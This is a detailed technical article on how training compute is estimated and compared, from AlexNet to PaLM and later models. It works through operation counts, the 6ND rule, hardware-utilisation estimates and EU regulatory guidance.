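# Training compute from AlexNet to PaLM: how the five-millionfold increase is measured and what it means

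## The two systems and the quantity being compared

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a machine-learning model. Algorithms and data also drive progress, but compute is the easiest of the three to measure, which is why OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* tracked it. AlexNet, an image classifier that three researchers at the University of Toronto built in 2012, took about 4.7 × 10^17 arithmetic operations to train. PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24, roughly five million times as many.

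### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto for the ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The training set held 1.2 million labeled photographs. Each entry could name five categories per test image, and theirs missed with all five on 15.3% of the images, almost 11 percentage points better than the runner-up. Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which cost $500 each at launch. One card did not have enough memory for the whole network, so he split it across both.

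A neural network is a long chain of weighted sums. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes how each neuron multiplies the outputs of other neurons by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total. Most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are weights. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters.

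AlexNet is a convolutional network, so most of its layers apply the same small filters at many places in the image. Each filter in the first layer covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. The layer applies 96 such filters at 3,025 positions each. It therefore uses about 35,000 weights to perform about 105 million multiplications, and as many additions, for a single photograph. The first-layer filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine those responses into larger shapes. The five convolutional layers are followed by three ordinary layers, in which every neuron has its own weight for every input. These three layers hold most of the parameters, and the last one produces a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

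The figure of 4.7 × 10^17 operations covers one network, but the contest entry averaged the predictions of seven. Five of them had the standard design and training set. If each of those five took as many operations to train as the one in the estimate, together they took about 2.4 × 10^18, and PaLM's total is only about a million times that. People who cite AlexNet's compute nearly always mean the single network, which is a reasonable convention.

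### PaLM

PaLM works on text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Narang and Chowdhery's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (2022), the vocabulary preserves every space, breaks unfamiliar characters into bytes and gives each digit its own token, so "2022" takes four. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

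The network is a transformer, a design that turns each token into a list of numbers and sends all the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. The attention part calculates, for each position in the text, how much weight to give to the other positions, and mixes information from them into the list at that position. In "Anna dropped the glass and it", for example, the list for "it" can pick up information about the glass. The feedforward part is an ordinary network of weighted sums that handles each position separately. Transformers usually compute attention first and the feedforward part afterwards, but PaLM's layers were rearranged so that the chips could compute both at once, which made training faster.

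Narang and Chowdhery describe PaLM as a dense, decoder-only transformer with 540 billion parameters. "Decoder-only" means that the model predicts each token using only the tokens before it. "Dense" means that it uses the whole network to process every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so does less arithmetic than its size suggests.

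*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists PaLM's training text as 780 billion tokens. According to *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), the text consisted of filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia and news articles, source code and social media conversations. Narang and Chowdhery report that 22% of it was in languages other than English and 5% was code. Nobody had to label the text by hand, because the model learns to predict the next token and the document already contains it, whereas people had to identify what was in each ImageNet photograph.

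### What training does

Training starts from parameters that are mostly random and improves them in small steps. In each step of AlexNet's training, the computer first runs a forward pass, calculating the network's output for each of the next 128 photographs. It compares these outputs with the correct categories, then runs a backward pass, working back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error. Finally, it shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. AlexNet's training made 90 passes over the data, using every training example once per pass, so the network processed about 108 million images in all. PaLM's training followed the same outline, but the network predicted the next token instead of a category.

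The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that for each layer, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as running the layer forwards. Training on an example therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as just running the network on it.

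Training a dense transformer takes about six operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass adds four more operations. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses this approximation and notes that the true number varies with the details of the software. The approximation fails for AlexNet because a convolutional network uses each filter weight many times per image, once at every position where it applies the filter.

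### Units

A FLOP is a unit of computational work: one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Writers often confuse the two. OpenAI's worked examples use "GFLOPS" for the work needed to process one image and "TFLOPS" for the speed of a graphics card.

A second source of error is the counting of multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition. Multiply-adds make up most of the computation in a neural network. Some software counts each one as a single operation because many chips perform it as a single instruction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of machine-learning models, counts it as two because chip makers do so when they state the speed of their products. Dividing a figure that uses one convention by a figure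 that uses the other gives a ratio that is off by a factor of two.

Large totals are easier to read in bigger units. A petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP. A petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at a constant 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI rounds this to 10^20.

| | AlexNet | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 4.7 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| PetaFLOP | 470 | 2.5 billion |
| Petaflop/s-days | 0.0054 | about 29,000 |
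| Time on a machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s | about 8 minutes | about 79 years |

All these units count every operation equally, even though chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision and low-precision operations take fewer computing resources. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, notes that the figures are not adjusted for this.

### What training compute leaves out

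Training compute here means the total FLOP used in a model's final training run. News reports often confuse it with other quantities that sound similar.

Training compute depends on how fast the chips run, how many there are and how long they run. Each of AlexNet's two GTX 580 graphics cards could perform at most about 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but no training run keeps a chip at its maximum, because the chip spends time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a run achieves. OpenAI assumed 33% for graphics cards when it had no better information, and Narang and Chowdhery report 57.8% for PaLM, which they describe as the highest figure up to then for a language model of that scale. PaLM ran on 6,144 of Google's own TPU v4 chips, so the number of chips alone accounts for a factor of about 3,000 in the five-millionfold increase. Faster chips,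 better utilisation and a longer run account for the remaining factor of about 1,700.

A company's total computing capacity is also different from the compute used to train one model. A company may own far more chips than it can usefully apply to one model, because splitting a training run across more chips brings diminishing returns. It also uses compute on experiments and failed runs, which the finished model's total leaves out. OpenAI argued that compute per model is still the number to track because it is the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. That seems right for comparing models, but compute per model would be a poor guide to how much a company spends on research.

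Running a trained model also takes compute. By the rule of two operations per parameter, PaLM needs about 10^12 FLOP to process one token, a tiny fraction of its training compute. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running, so PaLM would match its training compute after processing about 2.3 trillion tokens, three times the size of its training text. A popular product can process that many. As early as 2018, OpenAI wrote that most of the compute used for neural networks went to running them.

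Training compute is also different from training cost, because the price of a FLOP falls over time. Lennart Heim, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that PaLM cost between $9 million and $23 million to train, which is a much less certain figure than its compute.

### The five-million claim

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Max Roser's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (Our World in Data, 2022). Roser put PaLM's training compute at 2.5 billion petaFLOP, over five million times the figure for AlexNet, which he described as the AI system with the biggest training run a decade before. He used the dataset that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled to study the growth of training compute over the history of machine learning.

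AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP is 470 petaFLOP, and 2,500,000,000 divided by 470 is 5,319,148.9, the number in Roser's footnote. But the footnote is inconsistent, because it first gives PaLM's compute as 2.7 billion petaFLOP and then uses 2.5 billion in the division. The larger figure would make the ratio about 5.7 million. Epoch AI lists 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical text, so Roser may have copied the neighbouring entry, though this is a guess. The 2.5 billion figure is better supported. Epoch AI gives the same value for PaLM, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP, which would make the ratio 5.4 million. The ratio is more than 5 million with any of these figures, but both inputs to Roser's division have only two significant digits, so most of the eight digits in 5,319,148.9 are not meaningful.

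Roser's remark about AlexNet's rank needs a correction, because Epoch AI's table lists a larger run from July 2012. Google's "Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner" used 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, about 1.3 times AlexNet's total. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) describe this system in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct unlabelled images, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They then searched the network for neurons that had come to respond to particular things, and found one that could tell faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. Other neurons responded to cat faces and human bodies. The training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores.

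The Google network had a billion parameters, about 17 times as many as AlexNet, but used only slightly more compute. Part of the reason is that its filters, which each covered a small patch of the image like AlexNet's, had separate weights at every location, while AlexNet reused the same weights across the image. This raised the parameter count much more than the amount of arithmetic per image. Comparing the two systems by parameters would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference in compute.

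If the Google system is the baseline, PaLM's multiple falls to about 4.2 million. It is hard to be sure which of the two 2012 runs was larger, because their estimates differ by a factor of only 1.3. Even for estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident", Our World in Data gives a 90% confidence interval of a factor of three in either direction. Roser may also have used a version of the dataset with different entries, since its makers keep revising it. The safest statement is that AlexNet was among the largest training runs of its time.

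The ratio follows from the two totals, but the totals may be wrong, and an operation on a photograph in 2012 may not be comparable to an operation on a token in 2022. The hardest question is how much the extra operations improved performance. To answer it, researchers use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for predicting a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. They also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficient algorithms have become since a base year.

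## Estimating the two training runs in two ways

Neither total comes from a meter. Researchers calculated both from facts that the developers published, and anyone with the same facts can repeat the arithmetic. In the appendix to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI described two methods. The first counts the operations that the network needs for one training example and multiplies by the number of examples it processed:

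training compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × examples × passes over the data

The 2 converts multiply-adds into FLOP, and the 3 allows for the backward pass. The second method uses facts about the machine instead:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

OpenAI counted operations for most of its systems, used chip time for the rest and did both whenever it could. Comparing the two results is a useful check because the methods rely on mostly separate facts, such as the number of layers for the count and the number of days for the hardware estimate, so a mistake about one of these affects only one result. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

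The count is quick when the developers publish the number of multiply-adds per forward pass. OpenAI's example is ResNet, an image classifier from 2015 that needs 11.4 billion per image. Multiplying that by 2, 3, 1.2 million images and 128 passes gives about 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^19. For AlexNet, someone has to count the multiply-adds layer by layer.

### Counting AlexNet's operations

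The number of multiply-adds in a layer is its number of weights times the number of positions at which it applies them. Evan Shelhamer, a developer of the neural-network software Caffe, gave a figure for every layer of AlexNet after Sam (2016) asked Caffe users for the total in *counting no. of flops for a single iteration of alexnet*. The last column below contains Shelhamer's figures, and the other two columns follow from the sizes of the layers.

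| Layer | Weights | Positions | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 34,848 | 3,025 | 105.4 million |
| Convolutional 2 | 307,200 | 729 | 223.9 million |
| Convolutional 3 | 884,736 | 169 | 149.5 million |
| Convolutional 4 | 663,552 | 169 | 112.1 million |
| Convolutional 5 | 442,368 | 169 | 74.8 million |
| Ordinary 1 | 37,748,736 | 1 | 37.7 million |
| Ordinary 2 | 16,777,216 | 1 | 16.8 million |
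| Ordinary 3 | 4,096,000 | 1 | 4.1 million |
| Total | about 61 million | | 724.4 million |

The convolutional layers hold 4% of the weights but do 92% of the arithmetic. Shelhamer also counted the smaller steps, starting with the constant each neuron adds to its sum, which brings the total to 725.1 million. The remaining steps, such as applying a fixed function to each neuron's output, come to about 0.7 million operations, or 0.1% of the total, so estimators leave them out.

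At two FLOP per multiply-add, a forward pass on one image takes 1.45 billion FLOP, and the forward and backward passes together take 4.35 billion. Multiplying by 1.2 million images and 90 passes over the dataset gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

The inputs in OpenAI's AlexNet calculation give a slightly higher total than the one OpenAI reports. At 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, the total would be 490 petaFLOP (4.9 × 10^17 FLOP), but OpenAI lists 470 petaFLOP. OpenAI probably used about 0.725 billion and rounded the figure when writing it down, since Shelhamer's count of 725.1 million gives 470 petaFLOP.

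Several people in the Caffe thread thought that Shelhamer had made a mistake in the second layer. The first layer produces 96 sets of outputs, one per filter, but he counted each second-layer filter as receiving only 48. Grant Zietsman suggested in 2018 that the halving comes from the two graphics cards, and he was right. To fit the network into memory, Krizhevsky had put half the filters on each card, and in the second, fourth and fifth layers a filter receives only the outputs on its own card. Without the split, those three layers would need twice as much arithmetic, the total would be 1.14 billion multiply-adds per image, and the training run would come to 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP, over 50% more than with the split. Zietsman's own count, a little over 2 billion FLOP for the convolutional and pooling layers, is about what the undivided network needs.

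The other uncertainties are smaller. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 1.3 million training images in the conference abstract and 1.2 million in the later reprint, and using the larger number would raise the total by 8%. The factor of three is slightly too high for the first layer. The backward pass normally calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs, but the first layer's inputs are pixels, which training does not change, so software can skip that step. Skipping it would lower the total by 5%.

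Random cropping and mirroring don't change the count, because the network saw only one view of each photograph per pass. The training program cut out a random part of each picture and sometimes mirrored it, which gave up to 2,048 possible views of each photograph, according to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of Dive into Deep Learning.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills in its database, gives a formula for convolutional layers that seems to contain a typing error. It squares the height and width of the image and leaves out the size of the filters. For AlexNet's first layer, it gives about 96 billion FLOP, when the right answer is 211 million. Anyone repeating the exercise for another convolutional network can avoid the error by multiplying the number of weights by the number of filter positions, and then by two.

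### Checking AlexNet against its hardware

OpenAI assumed that AlexNet's training run lasted 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds. At their peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, the two graphics cards could have performed 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP in that time. OpenAI assumed that the cards achieved 33% of that total, which gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP, about 6% more than the count.

The two estimates agree so closely partly by luck. The 33% figure was a rule of thumb from OpenAI's experience, and nobody had measured it for this run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Applying that range to AlexNet gives hardware estimates from 3.0 × 10^17 to 9.0 × 10^17.

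The check is more informative when run backwards, by dividing the count by what the cards could have done at full speed. This gives an implied utilisation of 31%. A result above 100% would have proved the count wrong, and 2% would have been suspicious. But the check cannot settle the argument about the second layer, because the higher count of 7.4 × 10^17 implies 49%, which is also believable. This kind of check reveals large mistakes, such as a missing factor of ten, but misses smaller ones.

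OpenAI estimated the compute for four other systems both ways: an image network, a search that trained 12,800 image networks, a translation network and a speech recogniser. The two totals differed by at most a factor of about 1.5, and the gap was widest for the search. For the translation network, Seq2Seq, OpenAI's appendix gives a count of 7,300 petaFLOP, but the inputs it lists multiply to about 11,000. The hardware estimate of 8,100 lies between them.

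### The rule of six operations

Estimating a dense transformer's compute does not require a table of layers. Apart from attention, nearly all of its arithmetic applies each weight once to each token, so the number of multiply-adds per token follows directly from the number of parameters.

Take a single weight w that connects an input x to an output y. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies x by w and adds the product to y. In the backward pass, it already knows how the error depends on y. It multiplies that number by w, to find how the error depends on x, and adds the product to a running total. It then multiplies the same number by x, to find how the error depends on w, and adds that product to another total. Each weight therefore takes part in three multiply-adds per token, or six FLOP. For N parameters and D tokens,

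C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute. The derivation also covers a case that comes up when developers build on an existing model. If they freeze some of the parameters, the computer no longer has to find how the error depends on those weights, and Erben and colleagues accordingly count four FLOP for each of them instead of six.

For PaLM's 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, the rule gives:

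6 × 540 × 10^9 × 780 × 10^9 = 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP

This agrees with the figure in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

D must count every token the model processed, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has duties under the EU's AI Act, and some of those duties depend on training compute. An annex includes the example of an unnamed language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 164 passes through a text of 61 billion tokens. D is then about 10 trillion, and using the length of the text instead would make the compute estimate 164 times too small.

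For AlexNet, as a convolutional network, the rule gives a total about twelve times too low.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule's largest omission is part of the attention calculation. The rule counts the multiplications that use an attention layer's parameters to turn each token's list of numbers into new lists. The layer then compares each token's list with those of other tokens and mixes them together, and the rule leaves out these multiplications because they involve no parameters. The longer the text, the more comparisons each token needs.

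The size of this omission for PaLM can be calculated from the model's design. PaLM has 118 layers, each with 48 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. Each head uses lists of 256 numbers, and the model was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Comparing one token with another takes 256 multiply-adds per head, and mixing in the result takes another 256. Each multiply-add is two FLOP, and the backward pass requires twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is 12 × 256 = 3,072 FLOP per head for each pair of tokens. Multiplying by 48 heads, 118 layers and 2,048 positions gives 3.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. The rule gives 6 × 540 billion, or 3.24 × 10^12.

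Attention therefore adds about 1.1%, raising PaLM's total from 2.53 × 10^24 to 2.56 × 10^24. Even the 1.1% is a little high, because it assumes that every token attends to all 2,048 positions, while in a decoder-only model each token attends only to the earlier ones.

The rule omits more computation when the texts are longer. Erben and colleagues looked at Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Most of its training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used sequences of 131,000. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the simple rule for most purposes, and a fuller formula if developers start to train mainly on sequences longer than 100,000 tokens.

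In its annex, the European Commission treats attention as small enough to ignore when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This condition is almost certainly a mistake, since every language model meets it. Even with an input of a million tokens, the threshold would be only about 83,000 parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and others that the Commission cites applies the same condition to the model's width, meaning the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, which makes it a useful test. PaLM's width is 18,432, about a hundred times larger than a twelfth of its 2,048 tokens, which is consistent with attention being about 1% of the compute.

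The rule can also overestimate compute, especially for small models. A language model starts by looking up each token in a table that holds one list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The rule counts these numbers as parameters, but looking them up takes no multiplication. Epoch AI counted the operations used to train the original transformer, the translation model from the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. That model has 213 million parameters and was trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% too high. About 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables, and leaving them out lowers the estimate to 6.8 × 10^18. PaLM's table holds less than 1% of its parameters, so the error is negligible at that size.

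The remaining omissions are tiny. Updating the model takes a few operations per parameter but happens only once per batch of examples. In AlexNet's training, these updates took well under 1% of the arithmetic.

Together, these corrections change PaLM's total by one or two percent. If the parameter and token counts are right, the calculation is more precise than almost anyone needs.

### Two measures of utilisation

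The hardware method needs a figure for utilisation, and Google published two for PaLM. Narang and Chowdhery reported a hardware FLOPs utilisation of 57.8%, and Google's technical paper gives a model FLOPs utilisation of 46.2%. Both describe the same training run, but the hardware figure is higher because it includes computation that the chips repeated.

The backward pass uses the intermediate results from the forward pass, but a large model produces too many to fit in the chips' memory. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes the usual remedy, activation recomputation. The software stores only the inputs to each group of layers and discards the other results. It then recomputes them by running the forward pass a second time just before the backward pass, which reduces memory use but adds arithmetic.

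*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines the two measures. Model FLOPs are the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, however the software carries them out. Hardware FLOPs are the operations the chips actually perform, including repeated ones. Dividing either number by the time taken and by the chips' peak speed gives the corresponding utilisation.

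Repeating the whole forward pass raises the computation in a training step from three units to four, so hardware utilisation would be a third higher than model utilisation. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* multiplies another group's figures by 0.75 to remove the repeated work. PaLM's two figures differ by a factor of 1.25, which suggests that its chips repeated about three quarters of the forward pass. More selective software can repeat much less. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* gives a ratio of hardware FLOPs to model FLOPs of roughly 1 + s/6h for its own method, where s is the length of the text in tokens and h is the width of the model. With a text of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, the repeated work adds about 3%.

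Model FLOPs utilisation is the right measure for estimating training compute. The operation count includes only one forward pass per example, so the hardware estimate should do the same. Otherwise two identical models could have different totals because one team had less memory and recomputed more activations. The European Commission takes the same view and allows developers to leave out recomputed activations. But its hardware formula specifies only the average "GPU utilisation", so a developer who entered hardware FLOPs utilisation would include the repeated work.

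Utilisation varies so much between projects that guessing it is risky. Google lists a model FLOPs utilisation of 21% for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It lists 32% for Gopher, from Google's sister company DeepMind, and 30% for Megatron–Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia. Assuming OpenAI's usual 33% for GPT-3 would overstate its compute by more than half. Google adds that PaLM's figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because PaLM's rearranged layers are easier for the chips to run.

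### Checking PaLM against its hardware

Google's paper gives the machine time in a sentence that Heim quotes. PaLM trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and on 3,072 of them for 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps". The number of chips changed, so the periods have to be calculated separately and added:

6,144 × 1,200 + 3,072 × 336 = 8,404,992 chip-hours

This is about 3.03 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Google rates the TPU v4 at 275 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic that language models use, so at full speed the chips could have performed 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate then depends on the utilisation.

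| Utilisation | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 57.8% (hardware FLOPs) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 |
| 46.2% (model FLOPs) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.5 |
| 33% (OpenAI's usual assumption) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| 30.4% (implied by the count) | 2.53 × 10^24 | 1.0 |

With the correct measure, the hardware estimate is 50% higher than the count. Attention adds only 1%, so it cannot explain the gap. The shorter period on 3,072 chips cannot explain it either, because leaving that period out still gives a hardware estimate of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the count.

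The downtime and repeated steps mentioned in the note are the most likely explanation. Utilisation figures like the 46.2% are based on how fast a system processes tokens during training. At that speed, all 6,144 chips would have finished the 780 billion tokens in about 900 hours. Google used the equivalent of 1,368 hours on the full machine, so about a third of the chip time is unaccounted for.

Some of that time was downtime, when the chips did no useful arithmetic, and some went on repeated steps. When something goes wrong in a long training run, engineers return to a saved copy of the model, and the chips have to redo the work done since that copy was made. Google's sentence does not give separate figures for downtime and repeated steps. The chips may also have run below 46.2% for part of the run, for instance while engineers were still adjusting the software.

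The difference matters because repeated steps use FLOP and downtime doesn't. If all the missing time was downtime, the chips performed 2.5 × 10^24 model FLOPs. If it was all repeated steps at full pace, they performed 3.8 × 10^24. The true figure is in that range, probably nearer the bottom, since few people would describe a run that repeated half of its steps as having "some" repetition. The lower figure is better for comparing models because the discarded steps did not affect the finished parameters. Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring the compute that developers use on discarded branches of training for much the same reason.

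OpenAI's rough assumption of 33% utilisation gives a better estimate of PaLM's training compute than Google's measured 46.2%. OpenAI's figure is multiplied by the total training time a paper reports, so it partly allows for interruptions, while Google's applies to the chips when everything was working. Averaged over the whole run, PaLM's utilisation was 30%, and AlexNet's was 31% by the same calculation. Nearly all of the five-millionfold increase therefore came from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, rather than from better utilisation.

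The ratio of PaLM's training compute to AlexNet's also depends on the method. Counting operations for both systems gives 5.4 million. Estimating both from hardware, with OpenAI's 33% utilization for AlexNet and 46.2% for PaLM, gives 7.8 million. The 5.4 million figure is more reliable because the hardware estimate includes time lost during PaLM's training.

### Choosing a method

Estimators disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI prefers to count operations, since a hardware estimate usually needs a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators. Developers often keep a model's design and the size of its training data secret, but a company that rents out chips can confirm how many a customer used and for how long. The hardware method also works for training procedures that have no simple formula. These are good reasons to use it for checking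 a company's declaration. Counting operations is better for a historical comparison between two published models, because their designs and the sizes of their training data are not secret.

Erben and colleagues also compared the methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough information to use both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest combining them with a harmonic mean, an average weighted towards the smaller number. For PaLM that would give 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less accurate than the count alone. Averaging helps when nobody knows why two estimates differ, but PaLM's hardware estimate is too high for a reason that Google disclosed.

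The European Commission lets developers choose either method and asks for an estimate they believe is accurate to within 30%. PaLM's hardware estimate, with the 46.2% utilization figure and no allowance for downtime, would narrowly miss that standard if the operation count is correct.

One of the Commission's own examples looks much further off. It estimates the training compute of a language model with a billion parameters from 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, assumes a utilisation of 50% and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the rule of six operations, a model of that size would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The largest figure among the Commission's other examples is 36 trillion. It seems more likely that the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or that many of the hours went on something else, than that the model had so much training data. The Commission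 could have found the problem by checking how many tokens the model was trained on.

A hardware estimate can also be wrong because it uses the wrong peak speed, since the same chip has different peaks for different number formats. To estimate the compute of ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures, Epoch AI started from 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. OpenAI had not named the format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For the medical language model MedBERT, Epoch AI estimates that its answer could be off by a factor of four because it doesn't know the number format or whether the training used the chip's special matrix circuits.

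A checklist for a new estimate:

1. If the developers published the operations per forward pass, use the count. Find out first whether they treated a multiply-add as one operation or two. Once that is settled, expect an error of around 10%, as with AlexNet's image total.
2. For a large dense transformer, use 6ND, and make sure that D includes repeated text. The error is about 1% for PaLM and 6% for Llama 3.1 405B. It grows with very long sequences, and in small models the lookup tables can push the estimate too high by a third or more.
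3. For any other network whose design is public, add up the layers. Watch for connections that the developers removed, since missing the split between AlexNet's two cards would have added 57%.
4. If the design or the amount of data is secret, multiply chips, time, peak speed and model FLOPs utilisation. Subtract downtime if the developers reported it. Using the full period with a utilisation measured during normal running gave an answer 50% too high for PaLM.
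5. If nobody reported the utilisation, assume 30% to 50% for a large run on many chips, which Epoch AI considers typical, and expect an error of up to a factor of two. An unknown number format can add another factor of four.
6. If there is enough information for both methods, divide the count by the FLOP that the chips could have performed at full speed. A result between 20% and 60% is normal. Anything well outside that range means that one of the inputs is probably wrong.
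7. When comparing two models, use the same method for both.

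## Placing the pair among other landmark systems

The same methods give training compute totals for hundreds of other systems, so AlexNet and PaLM can be compared with them. The table below uses the totals and publication dates that Epoch AI lists for notable models. The last column shows each total divided by AlexNet's.

| System | Published | Developer and type | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
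|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | University of Toronto, image classifier | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| VGG16 | September 2014 | University of Oxford, image classifier | 1.2 × 10^19 | 26 |
| ResNet-152 | December 2015 | Microsoft, image classifier | 1.0 × 10^19 | 21 |
| GNMT | September 2016 | Google, translation | 6.6 × 10^21 | 14,000 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Google, translation | 7.4 × 10^18 | 16 |
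| BERT-Large | October 2018 | Google, language | 2.8 × 10^20 | 600 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI, language | 1.9 × 10^21 | 4,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI, language | 3.1 × 10^23 | 660,000 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | DeepMind, language | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 million |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | DeepMind, language | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1.2 million |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Google, language | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 million |
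| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI, language and images | 2.1 × 10^25 | 45 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | xAI, language, images and speech | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 billion |

PaLM's multiple is 5.3 million here because Epoch AI rounds its total. The unrounded count gives 5.4 million.

Training compute did not rise steadily from one landmark system to the next. ResNet-152 used slightly less than VGG16, which came out 15 months earlier. The original Transformer used about 1/890 as much as GNMT, another Google translation system from only nine months before. The Transformer is a landmark because of its design, which PaLM shares, rather than the amount of compute used to train it.

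Only six of the thirteen systems set a record for training compute in Epoch AI's data: VGG16, GNMT, GPT-3, PaLM, GPT-4 and Grok 4. VGG16 held the record for six days and GNMT for 19 months. PaLM used only a quarter more training compute than the previous record-holder, Google's FLAN 137B.

GNMT's training compute is less certain than its two-digit figure suggests. OpenAI started from a nine-day run on 96 graphics cards, which used about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP. The production system was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much text, but in one pass instead of ten, so its run should have been 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI used the geometric mean of that range, about 32. Its inputs give 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's entry, though OpenAI reported 6.9 × 10^21. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from 2 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^22.

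The last two rows are also uncertain, since neither OpenAI nor xAI has published a total and the estimates are based on indirect evidence. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, "likely" means accurate within a factor of 10, and "speculative" means within a factor of 30.

Grok 4's estimated total is about 200 times PaLM's. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a newer New York Times estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would be about twice Grok 4's total and two billion times AlexNet's. This estimate is available only second-hand, and the table omits it because Parekh does not explain how the newspaper reached it.

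PaLM's training compute is no longer especially large. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, a threshold four times PaLM's total.

### The growth rate from two endpoints

Epoch AI dates AlexNet to 30 September 2012 and PaLM to 4 April 2022, so 9.5 years, or 114 months, separate them. An increase of 5.4 million times is 22.4 doublings, because 2^22.4 is about 5.4 million. Dividing 114 by 22.4 gives one doubling every 5.1 months. The yearly growth factor g has to satisfy

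g^9.5 = 5.4 million

which makes g about 5.1. That both answers are 5.1 is a coincidence.
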